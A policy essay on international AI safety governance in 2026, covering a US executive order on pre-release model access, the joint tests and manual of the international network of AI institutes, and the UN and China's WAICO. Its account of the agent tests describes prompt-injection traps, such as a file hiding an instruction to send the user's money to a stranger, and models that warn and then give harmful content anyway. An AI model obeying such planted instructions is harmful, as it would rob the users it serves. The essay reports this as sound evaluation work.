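The security agencies took the lead in June 2026. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 sets up a two-part process for access to new models.

1. The agencies develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it.
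2. The agencies design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether its model will be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a company plans to let a few banks and power companies use a new model from 1 October, so they can repair their software, and to put it on sale in November. The government could have the model from 1 September. The company could also refuse, because the order rules out reading the section as creating a compulsory licence or permit.

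The Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Department of War) and the cybersecurity agency CISA (on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security) lead the process, which they had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up. The order requires them to consult several other officials, including the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST, but it does not name CAISI. NIST is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered.

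NIST nearly had no formal role in the section. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed order with a draft from May and found two notable differences. The signed version added the secretary of commerce, whose department includes NIST, to the officials to be consulted, and it cut the maximum period of access from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

CAISI may matter more in practice than the order suggests. It already had agreements with five leading developers and experience from dozens of tests, and the law firm DWT (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on its existing evaluations. The Treasury is less likely to have staff who can test a language model. But officials in the security agencies now decide what the results mean.

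The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone, although CAISI works on a wider range of risks. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen or deceived its users. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order does not help it do so.

A draft bill that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would require the secretary of commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. If the bill became law, the centre would have a statutory basis that a cabinet secretary could not remove by announcement. The bill would also replace "Standards" in the centre's name with "Security".

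On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force that is to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President J.D. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of these people comes from the Commerce Department or NIST, though others may have joined. The week before, Trump had said that the heads of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself.

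The American government has more ways to examine advanced models than it had in 2024, but the body that represents it in the Network has less say over them.

### What an institute can tell its foreign partners

Secrecy is likely to be the main drawback of this turn to security for an international agency. If CAISI tests a model three weeks before its release and finds that the model can plan most of an attack on a power grid, the developer will want the result kept private until it has a remedy. The NSA may want to know more before anyone else hears of it. But the same attack might work in Japan or Kenya, whose grid operators could use those three weeks to prepare.

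An institute that gives such warnings freely may lose its access to the models. Under Executive Order 14409, companies provide models subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A version without safeguards would help a competitor or a terrorist, so no sensible company would give it to an institute that might pass it on. But an institute that promises secrecy to get a model can't share much of what its evaluators learn.

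Before either institute changed its name, Adan and colleagues had already given this as one reason to keep unreleased models from the Network as a whole while its members cooperated on technical work. Their reasons suggest that what an institute should share depends on the kind of information, and the record since then helps to show which kinds might be shared and which withheld.

Methods are the easiest to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that non-profits in several parts of the world already use AISI's evaluation tools, and that other governments have set up similar institutes, often with British help. The lessons from AISI's accident in August are useful to anyone who tests agents and reveal nothing about a company's product. The exceptions are test questions that contain dangerous information and private questions that a developer could use to train a model to pass the test.

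An institute can also publish findings that cover several models. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government without access to unreleased models can use this estimate. If a closed model gains an alarming capability in January, that government should expect criminals to have a free equivalent by summer.

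Results for a single unreleased model are harder to share. An institute can share them with a partner it trusts if the company consents, as the British and American institutes showed when they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Without consent, it could perhaps pass on a bare warning, for example that a forthcoming model is much better at attacking industrial control systems. It should withhold the model, instructions for defeating safeguards that the company has not yet repaired, and any detailed answers about weapons, because few foreign governments need these to protect themselves.

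The recipient of a bare warning or assurance cannot check it. The first joint test by the Network's members looked at how small differences in method alter results, so "we tested it and it was below the threshold" means little to someone who does not know how the test worked. An agency that received only such verdicts would be passing on the conclusions of the two or three governments with access. China would have no reason to trust the agency, and Kenya would have little reason to.

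The agency could get round this by sending observers to a national institute while it tests a model. They could confirm that the evaluators followed an agreed procedure, while the results stayed at the institute. CAISI already lets evaluators from other parts of the American government join its tests, so the practical arrangements are plausible, but admitting foreigners would be a much bigger political step.

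Executive Order 14409 makes that step harder because the benchmark itself is classified. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments. Belfield's plan needs shared test procedures. If the NSA cannot reveal how it measures cyber capabilities, foreign testers cannot repeat the measurement and an international agency cannot adopt it as a common standard.

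The order could also affect Britain's early access to American models. A company that follows it exactly would show a covered model to the American government first and to other trusted partners afterwards. AISI would be an obvious partner, but the company and the American government would choose the partners together, so part of AISI's early access could depend on that government as well as on the developers' goodwill.

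Security bodies do share information with close allies. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, all members of the Network, have exchanged intelligence for decades in the Five Eyes alliance with New Zealand. The turn to security might make it easier for these four to exchange sensitive results, because they have secure channels and staff with clearances. The Network's other six members are outside the alliance. The four will probably share a good deal with one another and give the other six only summaries. That arrangement could support an agency of close American allies, which is roughly what Belfield expects, but it is a poor start for a worldwide one.

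The change also affects what the institutes could hand over to an agency. AISI's evaluators have become more valuable to the British government, which now consults them on national defence and will be slower to transfer them to an international body. In October 2026 the government, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly issued a package of measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Staff who have worked on secret tests could still join an agency as individuals, but they could not share some of what they know.

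AISI's methods are a better prospect. On 30 November 2026, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an AI safety agreement called the Manchester Compact. AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). An agency could use these standards without employing British evaluators if they contain procedures that a competent institute elsewhere could follow. If they contain only principles, other governments will still depend on what AISI and its American counterparts choose to tell them.

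## What the international network of institutes does and how it is run

The institutes have to agree on how to test before other governments can use AISI's methods, or anyone else's. They do much of this work in the Network. Its members have run three joint tests since 2024 and finished a first manual for evaluators in July 2026, with almost no organisation to support them.

### A coordinator but no staff

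The United States chaired the Network at first, and the American and British institutes shared secretarial work such as organising meetings and passing on information. Adan and colleagues found in 2024 that the Network had no secretariat, no dedicated funding and no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it as a gathering of different bodies rather than a body in its own right.

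In December 2025 the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government said it would help shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI, but did not mention a term of office, staff or funding for the role. The coordinator can circulate drafts and chase replies, but its officials work for the UK, and the other nine members cannot instruct them.

The American announcement of the founding meeting called the ten members the "initial" ones, which suggested more would follow, but the list was the same in July 2026. The announcements after the last two meetings do not explain how another country could join.

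Members appear to decide by consensus. The American and British governments did most of the organising, but the other members could still reject the first new name those two proposed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also describes the result of the December talks as a "preliminary consensus". But some members can act without the rest, as nine did when they tested AI agents in 2025.

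### One model, three different scores

The first joint test is the easiest to follow in detail, because the institutes published their scores side by side. In October and November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met every week to test Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results for two of them:

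| Institute | Maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The maths benchmark consists of word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The teams exchanged their code and records, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. If the limit cuts the model off after it has solved a problem but before it states the answer, the evaluator records a failure.

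In Singapore's first run, the model appeared to get about 10% of questions wrong, but the true figure was about 4%. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because the British had used different worked examples.

The reading benchmark includes questions that the text does not answer, to test whether a model makes up answers. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The highest and lowest F1 scores differed by 9.4 points, although no team had made a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporeans had given it basic instructions, and only the Singaporeans had added examples.

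Differences like these could decide whether a rule applies to a model. A treaty might require developers to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. If a model's scores differed as they did in the reading test, the American institute would find that it needed safeguards, but the other two would not. Developers would soon learn to have their models tested where scores were lower. An agency would therefore have to standardise how hard evaluators try to get good answers, as well as the questions they ask.

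Only the American institute ran the remaining benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had written all their worked examples in English. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to test fairly.

### Ten languages

That conclusion led to the second joint test, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore, with help from Japan and others, tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another model and people who knew the language both judged each answer, and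 the human judgement counted when they disagreed.

Safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. They were weakest against prompts designed to get around them and strongest on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, so a program that searched for warnings would count those answers as safe. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models refused indirectly because a direct no would be impolite, so a program might miss a real refusal.

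*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judging model disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Vij and colleagues concluded that human oversight remains necessary and that prompts have to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally. They treat the safety findings as indicative because they had only one set of results per language and few annotators. They also published the scores under the labels Model A and Model B without identifying the models, which is fine for studying methods, but a regulator could not withhold the names.

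### AI agents

The third test, published in July 2025, was the largest. It covered AI agents that use tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks.

To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, well below the rates for conversation in the language test.

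An agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed to complete roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. The low pass rates therefore reflect both unsafe behaviour and incompetence, and the share of unsafe behaviour could rise or fall as agents become more capable.

Judging was also harder. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judging models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. In some tasks an agent began to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. Annotators failed it for starting, but some judging models passed it because it had not finished. If automated judges are this unreliable, an agency would need people who can read agents' records in every language the agency tests, which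 would be slow and expensive.

For the cyber tests, Australia, the EU AI Office and the UK ran two downloadable models as agents on two sets of hacking exercises under varying conditions. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in one attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The evaluators also found that the agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Better agents would probably have found a way around the faults, but the evaluators may still have underestimated these two models. An agency that relied on a test like this could clear a dangerous model because faults in the test computers had hidden its abilities.

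### Who does the testing

Singapore and the UK led all or part of each of the three joint tests and ran models in all of them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recorded each member's role and found that eight of the ten members had run models in at least one test. They found no record of Canada or Kenya doing so. Kenyan staff wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. Kenyan staff were best placed to notice errors in how the automated judges scored Kiswahili, one of the three languages in which the judges were least reliable, but they had little control over the scoring.

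They argue that taking part does not make an institute independent if others control the computers and the rules. This is a fair warning for anyone building an agency on the Network, because a country that has only done translation and annotation may be unable to check a result it doubts. But the evidence does not show that anyone kept the Kenyans out. Canada, a rich country, has a similar role, and the study acknowledges that both may have chosen to specialise.

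By October 2026 the Network had published no further joint tests. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a smaller follow-up on agents that leak data during routine work. The members have instead worked together on written guidance.

### San Diego and the new name

CAISI hosted the meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, where members discussed automated testing with companies and technical organisations and adopted the Network's present name. The UK government said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also argued that better measurement would build the public trust needed for people to adopt AI. It did not explain why the Network had dropped the word "safety", the change that the news service MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without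 'safety'* (2025).

NIST wrote that CAISI, the American institute, was taking part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests. An institute with these aims can easily work on measurement, but would find it harder to join a body whose name suggested that AI needed restraining.

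The new name describes the members' earlier work fairly accurately, since all three joint tests were mainly studies of method. The change matters more for their future work, because it gives them an excuse not to discuss which results should worry governments. That discussion would have been a reasonable next step for a group devoted to AI safety.

### The first manual

Members published their points of agreement from San Diego in February 2026 and met again in Seoul in July. By then the Network (NAAIMES under its new name) had finished its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

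The members advise evaluators to first decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. Multiple-choice biology questions, for instance, measure what a model knows but don't directly measure how much it could help someone in a laboratory.

On comparability, they separate scoring from the way evaluators get answers out of a model. Scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ depending on the purpose. A company that wants to know which model works better with its existing prompt should use that prompt for both. A government that wants to know the most a model can do should find the prompt that suits each model best. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over the 2024 reading scores. The American approach was better for finding out what Llama could do, while the British score showed how it performed with plain instructions.

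When evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call *capability elicitation*, they may keep adjusting the prompt to raise the score and end up with one that works only on the questions they used. The members therefore suggest splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might study 4 closely, use 146 to improve the prompt and settings, and keep the other 50 hidden until the final test, which is the only one whose score counts. The members describe failing to keep the sets separate as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

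According to the last part of the manual, evaluators should start with small trial runs and save the model's full inputs and outputs, the exact version of the model and the code, and all the settings. The three institutes used records like these to find out why Singapore's maths score was too low. Evaluators should also read the records for signs that a model has looked up the answers online or noticed that it is being tested.

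This advice is sound, but it covers only a small part of what an agency would need. The members left out how to interpret results, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. The last two are close to the questions that worried governments at Bletchley. The members started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, and they say they may cover the other kinds later. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the members will next pay particular attention to agents.

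Some members have published separate posts on questions the Network has left open. Canada's institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED), that evaluators should share enough detail for readers to understand and trust a result, but withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons or successful methods for defeating safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform, and to start with a lightweight test.

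The manual is voluntary, but it could gain legal weight indirectly. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If European officials accepted the manual as a way to meet that requirement, it would become part of regulation, as Belfield's second phase requires, and its authority would come from the EU.

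### Does the Network deserve three points out of five?

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of the organisation that China has proposed, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) score how formal fifteen AI institutions and agreements are. Scores run from 0 to 5, with one point for each element of institutional thickness. The Network gets 3, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits get 2 each.

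They publish only the totals in their paper, so a reader cannot see there which three points the Network earned. Their source for the Network is the American fact sheet from its launch, which left governance and structure for later discussion. The documents support a lower score:

| Element | What the Network has | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | A mission statement with aims but no powers | Yes, on a generous reading |
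| Secretariat | None in 2024; the UK as coordinator since December 2025 | No |
| Budget | Separate national and private pledges for research | No |
| Voting rules | No formal procedure in 2024, and none in the announcements from San Diego and Seoul | No |
| Defined membership | Ten named members | Yes |

That makes 2, or 1 if a mission statement does not count as a charter. The most likely way to reach 3 is to count the member institutes that organise meetings as a secretariat, but by that standard any group whose members take turns organising meetings has one.

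The summits' scores look generous for the same reason. Each host used its own staff and money and chose its own guests, so a strict scorer might give the summits nothing. Guey and colleagues are probably right to rank the Network above the summits, since it has fixed members who continue working between meetings. They acknowledge that other readers could score individual cases differently and that they haven't tested how far independent scorers would agree. The ranking is therefore more useful than the numbers. The Network still lacks the staff, money and rules that governments would find hardest to agree on, so readers could wrongly take its score of 3 out of 5 to mean that it is more than halfway to being an organisation.

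### Did the United States leave?

Rost argues that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating function is therefore "increasingly nominal". Rost cites AI Now's statement on the renaming of the British institute, which is weak evidence for a claim about the Network. Better evidence is available, and it supports the claim about testing more than the claim about coordination.

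The American institute helped lead the Llama test, but the reports on the next two tests do not name it as a participant. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found a small exception, some American comments on the cyber analysis that accompanied the language test, but there is little documentation of this. Singapore's institute has since written of testing with nine other members, which would have to include the Americans. This is probably a mistake, since Seah and colleagues name only nine participants in all.

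The Americans therefore did stop testing with the others in 2025. "Withdrew" may be too strong, because the mission statement had not committed anyone to take part. It is also unknown whether they would join a test now, since the Network has not published a joint test since July 2025.

But the American government stayed in the Network. Five months after the agent test, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 NIST published the results on its site, said that CAISI had founded the Network and announced that it would take part in discussions at the New Delhi summit. The UK AI Security Institute still listed the United States as a member in July, though its account of the Seoul meeting does not say which members attended. The manual also clearly shows American influence. The members based it on a NIST document about benchmark tests and repeatedly refer evaluators to that document.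 They also cite a joint paper by AISI and CAISI on how to analyse test records.

Coordination since San Diego has also been more than "nominal", because ten governments agreed on a technical text. That is still a modest achievement, and American involvement has changed. In 2024 the American institute shared its code and test records with foreign colleagues to find out why their scores differed. Now it helps write general advice. An agency would need its members to share code and test records in this way regularly, and only the joint tests gave them practice at it.

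### What an agency could take over tomorrow

If governments founded an agency now, its staff could start with the manual, annotation guides and translated prompts from the language test. They could also use Inspect and Moonshot, free testing software from Britain and Singapore. They would know to avoid some mistakes, such as trusting an automated judge to evaluate responses in Telugu. Most of this is already public, so no member would have to give anything up.

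The personal contacts may be almost as valuable. The report on the language test lists 46 contributors, and 33 of them also appear in the report on the agent test, including everyone from the Kenyan and South Korean teams. The Network therefore has people in several countries who have already argued about borderline cases and know whom to ask when a result looks odd. An agency could hire some of them or invite them to advise it. But these contacts fade if people stop working together, which is one reason to regret the lack of new joint tests.

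The agency would inherit few results that are comparable across tests. Evaluators could compare institutes or languages within each test, but the three tests used different models and tasks, and Seah and colleagues warn against comparing their pass rates directly with those of the language test. The institutes have learned how to make results comparable but have not built a record that would show, for example, whether agents became safer between 2025 and 2026.

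The Network has no authority to pass on to a new international agency, and no right of access to unreleased models. Its members tested mostly models that anyone could download, and companies give early access to particular institutes under separate agreements. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI would not require the company to give a new agency access to its next model. The agency's own members would have to give it the power to demand access.

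The Network also has no inspectors. Evaluators employed by their own governments or by partner organisations ran the joint tests, and they examined the behaviour of models. To visit a data centre, or check that a company was using the model it had submitted for testing, an agency would have to train people for work that the Network's members have never done together.

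## American refusal, Chinese absence and competing institutions

Only governments can give an agency the right to test unreleased models or enter data centres, and two governments matter far more than the others. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. An agency that both countries joined could therefore reach about 90% of that computing power, compared with at most 85% without China and at most 25% without the United States.

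These figures understate China's importance. They make the United States look indispensable and China almost optional, which is close to Belfield's view, but Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and AISI found leading open models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. An agency without China could not test such a model before its release, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

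### What the United States has ruled out

At the New Delhi summit, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, "totally" rejected global governance of AI, yet the United States signed the summit's non-binding declaration. These positions are consistent if the administration objects to international authority but not to rules in general. Brookings points out that Kratsios called regulatory frameworks a "necessity" in the same speech and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

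In the autumn, President Donald Trump's administration became more willing to discuss AI's dangers, but no more willing to let an international body address them. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

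This policy still leaves room for much cooperation. The American government can sign voluntary declarations, help write testing guidance in the Network and let CAISI test models alongside an ally's institute. It might also accept a voluntary shared system for reporting AI incidents. It would have to reverse this policy to join a body that sets rules for American developers or inspects their data centres. A small secretariat for the Network is a borderline case. Its staff would make no rules, but the administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations and might see a permanent office as the beginning of another. Both summits now planned, in Geneva and the United Arab Emirates, fall within Trump's term, which runs until January 2029.

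The United States could probably stop the Network from becoming an agency, because the Network's members appear to decide by consensus. Nine members did test AI agents without the Americans, however. No country has a veto at a summit. In Paris, 58 countries signed the closing statement without the United States, and leaders in Geneva could found an agency in the same way. But if the United States stayed out, most of the leading developers would be outside the agency too.

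The administration is also offering other governments advanced chips. An agency would need to offer these too, because Belfield expects states to accept safeguards in return for them. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy", and the United States is building an export programme around that idea. Partner countries can have their own leading AI companies included in the export packages, American development lenders can help pay, and a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps will help install the technology. A government that can get chips this way, without accepting any international safeguards on advanced AI, has less reason to join Belfield's agency.

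The most developed American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. Its declaration is non-binding, like the AI safety summits' texts, but in July the State Department invited bids for three funded projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects are to build a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama.

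Pax Silica could conceivably become useful to an agency, since Belfield's chip agreement would require, among other things, a record of where chips go. For now it covers the supply of hardware and sets no safety conditions for the models that run on it. Tanner and colleagues held a closed discussion in July 2026 and summarised it without naming the speakers. Several participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap. They said that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

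### China inside the summits and outside the Network

China signed the closing texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but has never belonged to the Network. The Network grew out of the leaders' statement in Seoul, which China did not sign. China also lacked an official national AI safety institute at the time, although several Chinese institutions did similar work.

Before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues suggested that the Chinese government could become an associate member, which would let it join working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. The other members would not have to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. Britain had done something similar at Bletchley, where it invited Chinese officials to only some sessions.

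The alternative was to admit particular Chinese scientists or institutions as observers. Adan and colleagues named the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a benchmark that includes tests of whether AI models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank with its own evaluation platform. Observers would join projects with a fixed end date, so if the cooperation went badly, it would end on that date. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to the San Francisco meeting.

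The main objection to including China is that it could use what it learns to build stronger AI systems. Members could be reluctant to share details of a model's design, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, with a rival. American officials also raised concerns about how China might misuse AI.

These are good reasons to keep unreleased models away from Chinese evaluators, but much weaker reasons to exclude China from the work the Network has done so far, which mostly involved models that anyone could download. If the Shanghai AI Lab had joined the first test in 2024 and run the same public maths problems on Llama 3.1, the members would have had a fourth score to compare and a fourth team trying to explain why the scores differed. The Americans might have preferred not to show how they refined their prompts for the reading test, but the Network has since published general advice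 on that subject.

Observer status has a different weakness. A Chinese scientist can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability but cannot promise that the Chinese government will act on the measurement. CAICT could come closer to making that promise because it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but that connection would also make it the hardest candidate for Washington to accept.

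Both ideas looked more promising in 2024 than they do now. The American institute has since turned towards competition with rival countries, and China has alternatives to the network. In July 2026 CAICT launched its own international initiative, inviting organisations anywhere to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. With this initiative and a new organisation in Shanghai, China has little reason to accept a non-voting seat in other countries' network.

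Chinese experts remain interested in the subject. In 2025 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of the Paris summit, led the work. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, and from British, German and Brazilian universities. They recommended a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre.

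Participants in the July discussion added that the categories of risk in the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, a product of the Bletchley summit has influenced the rules of a country outside the Network without the involvement of any agency. The participants disagreed about the extent of this influence. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

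### The United Nations

China and the United States are both UN members, so the UN does not have to decide whether to invite them. All 193 member states could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Six months of consultations beforehand had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regional groups, presented its first report. Some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape how the world governs AI.

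The UN also has a procedure for creating new bodies, and neither the summits nor the Network has a comparable one. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, set up both the Dialogue and the panel by resolution. It could found an AI office in the same way, or call a conference to negotiate a treaty. Anything like inspections would require a treaty, because an Assembly resolution cannot oblige a country to let inspectors in.

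The UN's AI bodies are temporary. The panel has a three-year term. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which they promised to create the Dialogue. If the General Assembly does not renew the mandate, the Dialogue will end about a month before the Geneva summit. The summit series has no mandate, but it has a host for 2028.

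The panel will not make the case for an agency either. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This is a sensible rule for a scientific panel, but it means someone else has to propose a limit on dangerous capabilities. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same dangers as the panel's report, including biological risks. If governments at the summits lost interest in the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel could take over much of its work.

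Governments' priorities for the UN pose a deeper difficulty. In the consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN agency that followed its member states' wishes might therefore spend its first years training officials and widening access to computers. That work would be worthwhile and might persuade more countries to join, but the agency would still need a separate decision before it could test a frontier model.

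The United States sent a White House senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open model causes an incident. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, though those bodies may not agree to be coordinated.

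### WAICO

China has moved faster than the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members.

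The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions and elects its chair at an annual plenary session, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution" (Magliveras, 2026). The Secretariat carries out the decisions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that any state can join. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups and subsidiary bodies.

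WAICO is not yet fully operational. It was still settling its leadership in August. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that work to get the organisation running would continue (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The official announcements from July to November give no figures for staff or budget.

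There is still a serious case for WAICO as the start of an agency. Its members have already agreed on a founding text, a headquarters and a decision-making body, which the summits have not managed in three years. Its Council could create a working group on testing advanced AI without negotiating another treaty. Guey and colleagues found that no other established multilateral body combined membership open to every state, regardless of its political values, with an agenda centred on development. That combination is attractive to governments that have felt like outsiders at meetings run by other countries. Magliveras thinks that the UN could involve WAICO in the Global Dialogue, and that WAICO's work would be an obvious foundation if the scientific panel ever had to draft a treaty.

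UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that China launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries could not govern the technology, a remark that applies to both the United States and China.

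The foreign ministry lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among WAICO's signatories, and ten of the first 29 members are African. Participants in the July discussion were therefore too harsh when they described it as mostly an exercise in appearances, with few high-level signatories and few African ones. They were right that no Western country had signed. SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes only three in its European group, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, and none of the six past and future summit hosts.

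The participants were also right about the lack of clear commitments, which is the main reason to doubt that WAICO will become a central agency. Its stated aims include steering AI in a safe direction, but its three priorities are building capacity in developing countries, matching those who need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. None of these involves testing a frontier model or checking whether a developer has kept a promise. In November the foreign ministry again emphasised practical cooperation with the Global South. The Council could add safety work later, but its members have not asked for any, and few besides China have advanced developers to regulate. SESEC wonders whether members will have a real say or end up adopting China-led standards.

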